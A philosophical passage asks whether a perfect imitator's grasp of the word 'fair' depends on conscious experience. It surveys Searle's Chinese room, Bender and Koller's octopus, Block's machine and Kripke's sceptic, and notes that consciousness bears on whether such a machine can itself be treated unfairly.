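Whether a perfect imitator grasps "fair" is a separate question from whether it has conscious experience, although some arguments combine the two. The natural intuition that it would lack an inner life, and so would not feel hurt when it got the smallest slice, is about conscious experience.

The Chinese room argument partly depends on experience, because Searle asks what it would be like to be the man and relies on the fact that Chinese writing looks like meaningless squiggles to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevan Harnad, who defends the argument, also seems to link understanding to conscious states. For anyone who links the two, the systems reply succeeds only if the system is conscious. Jefferson's demand that a machine feel emotions also concerns experience. Turing admitted there was something mysterious about consciousness,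 but didn't think people had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think.

The other arguments don't depend on whether the imitator has experiences. Bender and Koller's octopus gets lonely, so it presumably has experiences, but they still deny that it learns what the messages mean. Block's machine lacks intelligence because it looks up its replies, and adding experiences such as pain would not change that. Kripke's sceptic considers feelings and concludes that they can't determine what a word means. So on each of these views experience is not enough for understanding, though some philosophers still think it is necessary.

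Experience may matter more for some value words than for others. A speaker who had never felt pain might be missing something about "cruel", because suffering is a large part of what makes acts cruel. Most arguments about fair shares are about who had what, who did the work and who promised what, and a speaker could follow these without having felt left out. Consciousness matters more directly to whether anyone can be unfair to the speaker. A machine might explain perfectly why Ana deserves the bigger slice, but nobody wrongs the machine by leaving it out if nothing can be good or bad for it.
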